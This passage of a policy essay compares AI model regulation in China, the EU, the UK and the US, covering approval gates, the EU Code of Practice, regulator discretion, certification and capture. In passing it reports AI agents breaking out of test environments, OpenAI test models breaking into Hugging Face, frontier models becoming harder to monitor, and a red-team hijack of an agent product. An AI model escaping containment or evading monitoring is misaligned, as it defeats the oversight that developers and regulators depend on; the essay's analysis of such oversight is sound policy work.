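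Misclassifying criticism as a call to action does not seem to explain why the models refuse it. When the researchers asked the four Chinese models to label the same requests by their collective-action potential, three did so, and they labelled political criticism with little such potential as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. Models that can distinguish the two but still refuse may be following a deliberately broad policy set by their developers.

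The developer may also be following the law as officials now read it. The standard lists harm to the national image as a risk, and ordinary criticism could cause that harm without mobilising anyone. Officials may also want more control over a chatbot than over social media, because a company produces the chatbot's answers while private citizens write the posts. The evidence therefore suggests over-compliance if officials apply the old social media policy, and ordinary compliance if they have adopted a stricter one.

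A more direct test would use questions that the standard says a model should answer. If models that had passed review refused 15% of them, when the standard permits only 5%, that would be good evidence that developers had made their models too restrictive, or that officials cared little about that limit. Researchers could also compare a model before and after its review. This would help separate the effect of the review from that of the training data, since decades of internet censorship have shaped the Chinese text that models learn from.

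### Dangers that the Chinese tests leave out

In August 2026, Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* described China's existing approval procedure as a gate for its future frontier models. China has the legal power to hold back a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, but it is less clear that the routine tests would identify one.

The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of socialist core values, discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. No group covers a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or escape its developer's control. Some test questions, such as those about terrorism, may touch on these dangers, and the standard also requires companies to look for software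 vulnerabilities and hidden backdoors. But the tests judge a model's answers to questions, so a model could refuse 99% of forbidden questions and still be able to carry out a long cyberattack once somebody got past its safeguards.

China's regime also covers only services for the public, so a company can train and use a dangerous model internally without filing anything. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing, and a similar incident in China could happen before the procedure applied.

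The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting capability thresholds in advance, and testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It finds that most of the 24 countries it covers are weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. The report doesn't represent any government's position, but its contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which shows that people close to the Chinese industry recognise the problem.

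In October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed export controls on some AI technology, including large language models. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports, citing a social media account linked to state television, that both companies had completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising overseas use. The account also said that access through a website or programming interface would be exempt, even when the underlying model was restricted.

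The Chinese proposal is nearly the reverse of American practice. The Commerce Department restricted hosted access to Fable, while the later American review reportedly exempts open-weight models. The Chinese proposal does not restrict hosted access but controls the transfer of the technology, which is easier to fit into ordinary export law. The published account doesn't explain why the DeepSeek and MiniMax models were acceptable, so other Chinese developers have two examples to follow but no known criterion.

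### How the EU lets developers define acceptable risk

The EU AI Act does not require official approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model, but it imposes duties from release. The heaviest apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". Models trained with more than 10^25 computational operations enter this group automatically, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can designate others (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026, *Studying AI Act Mentions*). Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

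The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Developers can find a method for deciding this in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It must divide each risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and justify its choices. It must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail.

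Suppose a developer defines three tiers for hacking. A model in the first can explain known attacks, one in the second can find new vulnerabilities with an expert's help, and one in the third can break into a well-defended network by itself. The framework might allow release at the second tier if safeguards block at least 99% of harmful requests, but not allow release at the third. If a new model scores just below the third tier, the safety margin could require the developer to treat it as a third-tier model.

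Under the Code, a developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria. It sends the AI Office its framework and, normally by the time of release, a report on the model. The AI Office can then question both the developer's conclusion and its criteria. A developer that set its third tier so high that no model would reach it for years would be following its own framework, but it might not convince the AI Office that the framework was adequate.

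This reduces the uncertainty without removing it. The developer knows which steps to take and what to document, and it can build on its existing policy, as OpenAI could with its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. But the developer doesn't know whether officials consider a 99% safeguard sufficient. California's SB 53 also lets developers choose their own thresholds, but the Code calls for more detail, and an expert office judges the developer's answer.

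### The Commission's powers and the first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. For general-purpose models, the AI Office can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models even before release, but the Act doesn't make developers wait for the result.

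The AI Office first used its powers within a month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer, dates its first requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models, which the Commission hasn't named. The AI Office asked them about safety, security, independent evaluations and how they monitor their models after release.

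The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't held informal talks with the AI Office. Companies already talking with officials avoided that formal request, which suggests one practical benefit of cooperating. If the answers to either set are inadequate, the AI Office could then conduct an evaluation.

In September the Commission linked its enforcement to the incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments. According to etailment, the Commission had sent formal requests to several companies and was building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. A spokesman said it was high time for developers to get these models under control.

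By late November, officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups also objected that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the capacity to check those claims.

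As of early December, the Commission isn't known to have restricted a model or fined a developer under these rules. But developers can learn something about the standard from its questions. A company that has had to explain how it monitors released models will probably document its monitoring more carefully next time, whether or not that makes anyone safer.

### Delayed products and the refusal to sign

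Technology companies often blame EU rules when their AI products arrive late in Europe. The best-known cases mostly involve other laws:

- Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions.
- Meta decided in 2024 not to offer its Llama models that handle images in the EU. It complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment, but the underlying dispute was about using Europeans' personal data for training.
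- Apple kept Apple Intelligence off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

All of these cases happened before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so those duties can't have been the direct cause. If we accept the companies' explanations, the cases are still examples of companies holding back products in response to broadly worded European laws. But a company that wants a law changed benefits from telling customers that the law is why they must wait.

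Some AI products are missing from Europe for reasons other than European regulation. A count of missing products in spring 2026 would have included Mythos as a European delay, although the White House was the one that objected to widening Project Glasswing. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed the literature and found six groups of reasons for abandoning AI systems. One group was legal concerns, including a lack of guidance from regulators. The others included costs, technical problems and changes in company priorities, any of which could also explain a cancelled European launch.

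A better measurement would compare launch dates in the EU with those in Britain, where the AI Act doesn't apply. If the gap grew for frontier models after August 2025 but stayed the same for simpler AI products, the Act's duties for frontier models would be a plausible cause. Privacy law would be a less likely cause, since Britain kept privacy rules similar to the EU's.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code by August 2025, although Google warned that the Act and the Code might slow European AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act.

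The Code is voluntary and Meta must still meet the Act's requirements by other means, so its refusal to sign isn't under-compliance in itself. Meta does give up the best available indication of what the AI Office will accept, and the Commission has warned that non-signatories may get more requests for information. Signing isn't necessarily defensive, since a company that already had a safety framework might sign because adapting it was cheaper than finding another way to prove compliance. The list of more than 180 signatories that the Commission published in 2026 is for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, so it isn't evidence about either choice.

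### Surveys and the rules for high-risk uses

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses are separate from its duties for frontier models. They apply to systems used for purposes such as hiring or medical care, regardless of how powerful the underlying model is. Providers must assess these systems before putting them on the market. Help Net Security reports that recent amendments postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A German company that delayed a recruitment tool in 2026 may have been reacting to these rules, but its decision is not evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic responded to the Code.

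Most of the evidence on legal uncertainty concerns the Act in general or these high-risk uses. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies and surveys in which uncertainty made companies hesitate to invest and left them unevenly prepared. Companies had reason to be uncertain about technical requirements, because European bodies hadn't finished turning the Act's broad requirements into detailed standards. But surveys usually record what managers say they feel or intend. To measure any effect on investment, researchers would have to compare what hesitant companies actually invested with what similar companies outside the Act's reach did.

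Deckenbrunnen and colleagues don't think lawmakers should remove all the uncertainty at once. Developers and officials learn what a phrase like "appropriate risk management" can mean by testing real systems and arguing about the results, and detailed rules written too early could cut that learning short. This doesn't help a small company that lacks the money to serve as a test case for others.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues studied what developers did, instead of asking them, by searching more than four million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, along with discussions and records of changes. Only about 1,500 of these items mentioned the AI Act. In the descriptions that mentioned it, developers mainly claimed compliance or stated who was responsible for it, often the user, and gave little detail about how they had complied.

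A sentence that passes responsibility to the user takes almost no effort to write and is plainly meant to protect the developer, so it resembles very small-scale defensive compliance. Such sentences were rare, which suggests that the Act hadn't led ordinary developers to produce large amounts of defensive paperwork. But the researchers stopped collecting new records on 2 September 2026, one month after enforcement began, and a developer can comply without mentioning the Act. Most projects on Hugging Face also fall far below the threshold for systemic risk, and frontier companies would keep their most sensitive compliance work private.

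### Guessing wrong before and after release

Suppose a model earns $50 million a month and its developer has done too little safety work. Under a Chinese-style gate, officials refuse the model and the developer needs three more months to pass, which costs it $150 million. Under an EU-style system, the developer releases the model immediately. If officials discover the problem, they take the model off the market for three months and fine the company $300 million, which is 3% of an annual turnover of $10 billion. The total is then $450 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

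The penalty after release is three times the loss from being refused approval, but the developer faces it only if officials find the problem. The two systems therefore give the same incentive when the chance of discovery is one in three. If the chance is 20%, the developer's expected loss is $90 million, so it has less reason to be careful than it would under approval before release. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss rises to $225 million and the developer has more reason to be careful. Europe's test facilities and information requests matter even if the Commission rarely punishes anyone, because they affect how likely developers think discovery is.

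Even a developer that guessed right has to wait for approval in China, and a two-month review would cost the company in this example $100 million even if officials found nothing wrong. In the EU, it loses no sales while officials read its report. This is a strong argument for enforcement after release when most developers are careful and most mistakes are reversible.

The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. The public bears any harm that occurs between release and discovery, and a fine can't undo a large cyberattack or retrieve published weights. China's approval requirement at least lets officials act before the public can use a model, although its current tests are mainly about speech. The EU's rules list chemical and biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but officials may identify a problem only after people have begun using the model.

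Officials also face different pressures before and after release. When a provincial office in China holds up an unreleased chatbot, few people know what they are missing. If the Commission withdrew a model that millions of Europeans used at work, it would hear from them the same day, as American officials did from customers who lost Fable. The Commission may therefore tolerate more risk in a model already on sale than it would have accepted before release. Developers might expect this and aim for a lower standard of safety.

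A Chinese developer that gets its filing number has an official decision to rely on, even though the regulator can still act against later content. A European developer receives no equivalent decision, so if it hears nothing from the AI Office for six months, it cannot tell whether officials are satisfied with its risk criteria or have not examined them yet.

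## How regulator expertise and negotiation change the outcome

The best argument for giving officials discretion is that an official who understands a model can ask for the tests that suit it and skip the rest. But an official who doesn't understand the model may accept the developer's view of what needs testing, copy what the agency asked of the last applicant, or refuse to approve anything that might later cause trouble. A developer may therefore get quite different decisions under the same standard, depending on which official applies it.

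Suppose half of all new frontier models are dangerous enough to need 16 weeks of testing and the other half need only 4. (These numbers are invented.) A rule that requires 16 weeks for every model never tests a dangerous one too little, but it wastes 12 weeks on each of the safer ones, or 6 weeks per model on average. An official with discretion instead decides which group each model belongs to, and is right with probability *q*. This reduces the average waste to 6(1 − *q*) weeks, but a fraction (1 − *q*)/2 of all models are now dangerous and reach the market with too little testing. If each of these does as much harm as *W* weeks of delay, discretion is better than the rule when

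*W* < 12*q*/(1 − *q*)

An official who is right 90% of the time does better than the rule if *W* is below 108 weeks, but one who is right 60% of the time does better only if *W* is below 18 weeks. If *W* is 1,000 weeks, because an undertested model might cause a catastrophe, the official has to be right almost 99% of the time to do better than the rule.

The example assumes that officials make both kinds of mistake equally often. But an official who fears blame will probably treat a model as dangerous when unsure about it. This caution makes release safer but brings back most of the wasted testing, and the developer can't plan for it the way it could plan for a 16-week rule.

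### Inspections in India

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, measured the value of inspectors' own judgement at an Indian environmental regulator that enforces emission limits for industrial plants. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than the others.

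The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. The regulator concentrated its chosen inspections on a few plants. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator picks its targets. In the model's simulations, inspections that the regulator assigns reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

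The regulator achieved this with poor information about which plants were polluting, so officials don't need to know a great deal for their judgement to be better than chance. The study finds that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. The threefold figure comes from the simulations, so it depends on the model being roughly right. The experiment shows only that the extra random inspections had little effect.

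For AI, this supports letting government testers decide where to look. A team that suspects a model's hacking safeguards are weak should probably spend its time on them, instead of running the same list of tests on every model. It gives much less support for letting officials decide what counts as safe, because the Indian plants already had emission standards and inspectors had discretion only over which plants to visit. The study also doesn't measure whether any plant spent more on pollution control than the regulator required.

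Targeting has a drawback that could matter more for AI. A plant that expects less than one visit a year has little to fear from inspectors, and a developer that officials trust might be in the same position. If officials trust the wrong developer, they may not find out until something goes wrong.

### Penalties in California

California gives its water regulators considerable freedom over fines. Nine regional boards enforce limits on what treatment plants may discharge. The boards' staff first calculate a penalty from the severity of the violation and the sensitivity of the water. They then adjust it for factors such as whether the violation was accidental, whether the plant has done it before and whether it can afford to pay. Board members, who work part-time, can change the amount again, and did so in 24% of penalty cases from 2009 to 2015.

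In *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, Kang and Silveira (2021) asked whether regulators' freedom to vary penalties does any good. They used records of every known violation between 2000 and 2014 and focused on plants that treat household sewage. Similar violations often led to different penalties, which could mean that some officials were biased or lazy, or that they were sensibly adjusting penalties to different plants.

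To tell these apart, Kang and Silveira estimated a model in which the regulator sets a schedule of penalties for each plant and the plant then decides how careful to be. The regulator knows roughly how much compliance costs for each kind of plant, but not for a particular plant. In the mid-2000s, a reform made penalties easier to impose by introducing a new computer system and a statewide enforcement office. Average penalties rose, and seeing how plants responded helped the researchers estimate the model.

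They then calculated what would happen at 221 plants under different conditions. If every plant faced a regulator with the same typical priorities, the spread of penalties would shrink by only 11%, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Most of the variation came from differences in the plants' compliance costs. The table shows the predicted effects of two limits on the regulators' discretion.

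| Limit on discretion | Average violations | Average penalties |
|---|---|---|
| The same penalty schedule for every plant | Down 6% | Up 1% |
| A fixed penalty for each violation, which can differ between plants | Down 6% | Up 16% |

Both limits appear to help a little, since violations fall. But under a single schedule, large plants and those that pose a high threat to water quality would tend to violate more. Kang and Silveira also found a set of tailored schedules that would reduce violations by the same 6% with total penalties 2.5% lower than under the single schedule. Penalties are costly for the regulator to impose, so this is a modest saving.

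The study can't show whether the regulators had the right priorities. As an extreme case, Kang and Silveira considered a regulator who cared a great deal about water quality and hardly minded the work of enforcement. Under this regulator, violations would fall by 51% and penalties would rise by 77%. If every difference between this regulator and the real ones came from corruption or lack of effort, these would explain about half of all violations. The true share is probably much smaller, but the results are consistent with both a well-run agency and a badly captured one.

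The finding about compliance costs is a reason not to infer favouritism from unequal treatment alone. Fable 5, for example, faced harsher restrictions than GPT-5.6, but whether that was fair depends partly on what each precaution would have cost.

However, the results don't support keeping companies uncertain about what the regulator will demand. In Kang and Silveira's model, each plant knows its own penalty schedule before it decides how careful to be, and discretion helps because the regulator adjusts its demands to the plant. The plants' permits also specified their discharge limits, and the regulators could learn from thousands of violations over 15 years. An AI regulator has few cases and no agreed limits, and it has to decide before any violation has happened.

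### A certificate negotiated for one model

*Certified Safe* proposes an aircraft-style certification for AI models, which would combine tailored demands with advance notice. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy would certify the models.

The developer first talks to the agency informally, soon after releasing its previous model. They discuss which features and abilities the developer could show to be safe, and start negotiating a timetable around the developer's preferred release date. Both can also start researching how to test anything unusual in the design. The developer then reports how much computation it plans to use. If this is above the threshold, the formal process begins, though the agency may also require the process for a smaller model with a novel feature.

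Before training starts, most projects get an oversight board of independent machine learning experts, senior officials and any consultants the board asks for. The developer applies to the board for permission to train, describing the model's design and training data, the security and safety measures, and the abilities it expects the model to have at several points during training. Salvador argues that developers would have good reason to predict these abilities accurately, because they would have to pay for unnecessary precautions if they predicted too much and might have to stop training if the model did better than expected.

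During training, the developer and the agency draw up the Certification Basis and the plan of experiments. After training, the developer runs the experiments and officials check the results against the list of requirements. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a document stating how the developer may deploy it, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

Suppose one requirement is that the model must not help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The developer might propose giving the model to 100 beginners and comparing their written plans with those of 100 people who have only a search engine. The agency might reply that written plans aren't enough and ask for a laboratory test with harmless materials. If they agree on the test in the second month of training, the developer can recruit people and book a laboratory while the model is still training. Agreeing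 on it after training would delay the release while the developer made these arrangements.

Each stage gives both sides a way to hold out. The table lists what the developer reveals under the proposal and the tactics we might expect from each side given its incentives.

| Stage | What the developer reveals | What officials could do | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early talks | Planned computation, unusual features and preferred release date | Warn that a feature will be hard to certify | Keep its plans vague, or plan to stay just below the threshold |
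| Before training | Design, data and predicted abilities | Reject the predictions, so training can't start | Give wide ranges for its predictions |
| During training | Results from saved versions of the model | Keep adding requirements | Propose only experiments it expects to pass |
| After training | Results of the agreed experiments | Find the evidence inadequate | Complain publicly that officials are holding up a finished product |

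The timing of a disagreement affects who wins it, because a developer may give in when arguing would delay a release. Suppose officials ask for a test that costs $10 million and adds nothing to safety. A developer that contests it has a 60% chance of winning, so contesting saves $6 million on average. If the argument delays the release of a finished model that would earn $50 million a month by one month, the developer should pay for the test. If the argument happens during training and costs only $1 million in staff time, the developer should contest it. Early negotiation can therefore prevent some defensive compliance, if officials don't reopen the question later.

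The proposal would make them less likely to do so, because the parties write the list before the tests begin. This is close to the commitment that Henry and Ottaviani find valuable in their model. But an AI model may turn out to have abilities that nobody predicted, and a regulator that promised not to add requirements would then have to approve something it had never considered. If the regulator can add requirements for "unexpected" abilities, much of the bargaining will be about which abilities count as unexpected.

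*Certified Safe* supports its approach by citing the FAA's safety record, noting that as of 2024, American commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. A congressional investigation later found that Boeing had withheld important information about the flight-control software involved. American aviation is still extremely safe, but a negotiated process can fail badly when officials rely on the applicant to tell them which parts of a design deserve attention.

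### How one agreement becomes the next applicant's precedent

A certification basis formally applies to a single model, but the next applicant will probably inherit much of it. An official writing requirements for a second company will start with the first company's list. The official would have to explain any requirement they left out, especially if the second model later caused harm, but wouldn't have to explain the ones they copied.

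Using an earlier approval as a precedent can save everyone time. If the first developer and the agency spent three months working out how to test a model for help with biological weapons, the next developer can reuse the method. But a precedent can also preserve a demand after the reason for it has gone. For example, the first company may have agreed to an extra month of tests because it had recently had data stolen. The second company has had no theft, but its reviewers may see only that the last approved model went through the extra month.

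A developer that expects this has the same reasons as in the approval model to resist tests that its later AI systems would also need, or to offer expensive tests that smaller rivals can't match.

Whether precedents make approval more predictable depends on who can see them. When the FAA's ordinary rules don't cover a novel feature of an aircraft, it sets special conditions and publishes them for other manufacturers to read. An AI certification basis would be harder to publish, because it might reveal a model's design or describe a weakness that criminals could use. Salvador wants strong protection for companies' confidential information and points out that the FAA protects design data. But if the whole agreement stays secret, only the agency and the first developer learn from it, so that developer's staff can remind officials of what they accepted last time, while a newcomer has to start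 from the beginning.

### Who can test a frontier model in 2026

The agencies that might negotiate such an agreement differ in expertise and power. The table compares three of them. Its funding and staff figures are from earlier years and give only a rough idea of the agencies' size in 2026.

| Body | Money and staff | Access to models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024, under its earlier name | Voluntary agreements with developers | None of its own, but it belongs to the department that runs export controls |
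| AI Security Institute (UK) | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023; about £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Voluntary agreements with developers | None |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 140 staff planned in 2024, including lawyers and economists | Can demand documents and evaluate models | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

CAISI's $10 million in funding for 2024 was less than a tenth of what Salvador says it cost to train a leading model that year. Money is an imperfect measure of expertise, because a few good testers can find problems that a developer missed. In 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI's staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with another technique. OpenAI fixed the flaws within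 one business day. This is a good example of informed officials asking for something specific and useful, although the main public account comes from OpenAI.

CAISI also has some experience with complete models. In late 2024, under its earlier name, it and the UK institute published joint test results for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1. In 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI sent experts to Washington for CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6, which shows how much officials still depend on the developer to explain its product.

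The report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments is best treated as unconfirmed. A lack of new publications wouldn't prove it, because the government now classifies much of its work on models' hacking abilities, and developers may object to publishing results about unreleased products. A written instruction or an account from a named official would be better evidence. If the report is true, CAISI would be less useful to developers it hasn't tested, since published assessments show which tests its staff use and which results worry them, though it wouldn't necessarily be worse at testing.

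The UK institute has probably had the most money for this work, and its staff tested Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model. But it can't stop a release. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the British government created the institute to monitor risks but didn't regulate frontier development. A new government promised in 2024 to fill that gap and hadn't done so a year later. The paper proposes a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced developers. Such a regulator could use the institute's expertise, but companies might become less open with testers whose findings could block a model's release.

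The AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but has had to build up its technical capacity. Its planned staff of 140 also had to cover subjects besides frontier models, and in 2025 the Commission looked for contractors to provide about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. Until its own test facilities are ready, the AI Office will have to rely more on documents that developers write.

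Under Executive Order 14409, the most important American reviewer is the NSA, whose capacity to test AI models is secret. The agency presumably knows more about hacking than any of the three bodies in the table. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for which models are covered and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has the expertise and authority to catch mistakes.

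The article proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities, contracts with the Defense Department and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

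This would make the assessors independent of the developers but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and already pays for much of their work. A centre might hesitate to report that its main customer had set a poor standard. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was in 2026, might also doubt that the assessor was neutral. Using several centres and comparing their results would help more with technical mistakes than with this lack of independence.

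### What each side needs from the other

A frontier developer needs officials' goodwill for its next model as well as its current one, and if review is voluntary, the officials need the developer to submit that next model. Repeated dealings can make both sides more honest, but can also make them reluctant to antagonize each other.

In an invented example, a developer could earn an extra $100 million by hiding a bad test result. Officials have a 20% chance of finding out, and if they do, they will spend two extra months reviewing each of its later models, which costs the developer $100 million per model. If the developer expects to submit two more models, hiding the result costs it $40 million on average, so it gains by cheating. If it expects to submit ten, the average cost is $200 million, which is more than it would earn by cheating. The threat of longer reviews is weakest for a company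 that is close to bankruptcy or about to leave the market.

It is also weak if officials rarely discover violations. According to *Certified Safe*, a developer might report false data because its model is unsafe, because it wants overwhelming evidence to get a quick approval, or because a few results look embarrassing. A developer could also use the model internally without approval, or release a different version from the one officials tested.

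Regulators often rely on companies' own reports. In California, 95% of recorded water violations came from the plants' own monitoring reports, according to Kang and Silveira. But those reports contain measurements of known pollutants, which an inspector can check by taking another sample. A developer's report on whether its model might deceive users involves many more choices about what to measure, so two honest teams could reach different answers.

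Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show that it matters who pays the tester. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to report what the plants wanted. In a two-year experiment, researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent agencies recheck a random sample of their reports. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Reporting improved, and 3ie, an organisation that funds and reviews evaluations of development programmes, says the plants in the scheme reduced their pollution. In January 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its audits.

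A similar system for AI would face a shortage of testers. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign at random, but only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them need the developers' cooperation to do other research. The central pool would be easier to copy. If every developer paid into it and the regulator chose the testers, a tester wouldn't lose its fee for reporting unfavourable results.

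Agencies without legal power depend even more on developers. If the UK institute publishes a harsh assessment, the developer can withhold its next model. The institute's staff may therefore tell the developer about a problem privately and say less in public. That could be sensible, because a private warning often gets a problem fixed before anyone can exploit it. But other developers then learn less about the standard, and the public can't tell whether the institute is working well with the developer or is afraid to criticize it.

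Developers also have political influence. American officials want US companies to stay ahead of China's, and they use the US companies' models themselves. If a developer says a review is helping foreign competitors, the reviewers' superiors may be sympathetic. This argument works best for companies whose products the government most wants, and their models may also be the ones that most need checking.

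### Small developers at the same table

Salvador acknowledges that his process may be too burdensome for small or new companies, and mentions subsidies and other support as possible remedies. Much of the burden is the same whatever the company's size. For example, if a developer needs a $5 million team to deal with officials, plan experiments and write reports, the team would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million.

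Support payments could cover such a team, but experience is harder to provide. In *Certified Safe*, the board decides how closely to supervise a project based partly on how mature the applicant is and how well it knows the process. This is a reasonable way to use limited staff, since an experienced company is less likely to make simple mistakes. It also means a company's past approvals make its next one easier, even if its new model is more dangerous than a newcomer's.

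Informal access makes the difference larger. Some companies attended the White House briefing on its unpublished review framework, while others relied on news reports. A company that can ask an official whether a test is necessary can skip it if the answer is no, while a company without that access will either run the test to be safe or leave it out and risk a refusal. In the approval model, the company without access has the larger σ, so it spends more and is still more likely to be refused.

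Access to the finished models raises a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists complains that the order sets no criteria for "trusted partners", so nobody can check whether an organisation deserves early access. If a small security company doesn't become a partner, its competitors may be testing and selling products built on the new model before it can apply.

Regulators may also give better-off groups more attention without intending to. Kang and Silveira estimate that California's regulators treated a violation as 47% more harmful if the plant was in a county with a high average income. They interpret this as regulators responding to what residents want, since richer people tend to care more about a clean environment. Another possible explanation is that richer residents are better at complaining. An AI regulator that mostly hears from large developers and large banks may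 think of their worries as the public's.

### Capture and the case for continuing talks

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it regulates at the public's expense. This can happen without bribery. Officials who spend every week with a developer's engineers may come to share the engineers' view of which risks are realistic, especially if they have few other people to ask.

People also move between the government institutes and the developers. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung both worked at OpenAI before taking senior positions at the UK institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, later joined Anthropic. None of these moves is evidence of favouritism. Governments can hardly build expertise in frontier AI without hiring people who have worked on it, and people who know both sides may help each understand the other.

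Officials may be lenient toward companies that could later hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann studied this among US patent examiners, who also decide whether to approve applications under fairly broad criteria. In a 2018 working paper, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, they found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the companies that later hired them, and that this leniency reduced patent quality. AI officials might be more careful, because a bad approval could be much more visible than a bad patent. But far fewer companies could hire them for similar work, so each one matters more to their careers.

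Agencies can make poor decisions without being captured by the companies they regulate. Kang and Silveira cite work by the economist Clare Leaver showing that a wish to avoid public criticism can lead officials to do so. Such an official may be more lenient with a company that would complain loudly than with one that would stay quiet. To an outsider, this could look the same as favouritism towards large developers.

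Despite these dangers, regular talks can spare developers a lot of pointless work. A developer that knows reviewers ignore half of its planned report can leave that half out and spend the money on safeguards. The approach Schuett and colleagues recommend, with broad principles at first and close oversight, would hardly work without such contact, since officials have to learn from developers before they can write sensible rules. An agency that refused to talk to companies would stay independent but uninformed, and an uninformed agency can quickly lose the advantages of discretion, as in the example at the start of this section.

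Capture and useful dialogue can both reduce what a developer spends, so a drop in spending doesn't show which one occurred. In the approval model, if talks reduce σ from 20 to 5 and leave the average bar at 50, the developer's spending falls from about 74 to 60, which removes some over-compliance. If the talks also persuade officials to lower the average bar to 35, spending falls to about 45. The developer would describe both cases as a clearer and more efficient process, and the officials might sincerely agree.

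Somebody has to check the models, not just the spending, to tell whether negotiation cut unnecessary work or lowered the standard. If a team independent of the developer tests a sample of approved models and finds no more serious problems than before the talks began, the developer was probably doing unnecessary work. If the team finds more, officials have probably lowered the standard. That might still have been right if the old standard was too high, but officials should then be able to explain what they learned from the developer that changed their minds.

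## Ways to limit discretion without fixing the standard

A government can leave "acceptable risk" undefined and still publish which models it reviews, how long a review lasts and what a refused developer can do next. These limits are easier to write than a safety threshold, because nobody has to know in advance how dangerous the next model will be. Some help developers predict the decision, while others only make an unpredictable decision quicker or easier to challenge.

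### What clearer guidance is worth

In the earlier approval model, σ is the developer's uncertainty about the bar. If guidance cuts σ from 20 to 5, the developer's best level of effort falls from about 74 to 60, and its chance of passing rises from 88% to 98%. Its expected cost falls from about 86 to 62. A little over half of that saving comes from lower spending, and the rest comes from the lower risk of refusal.

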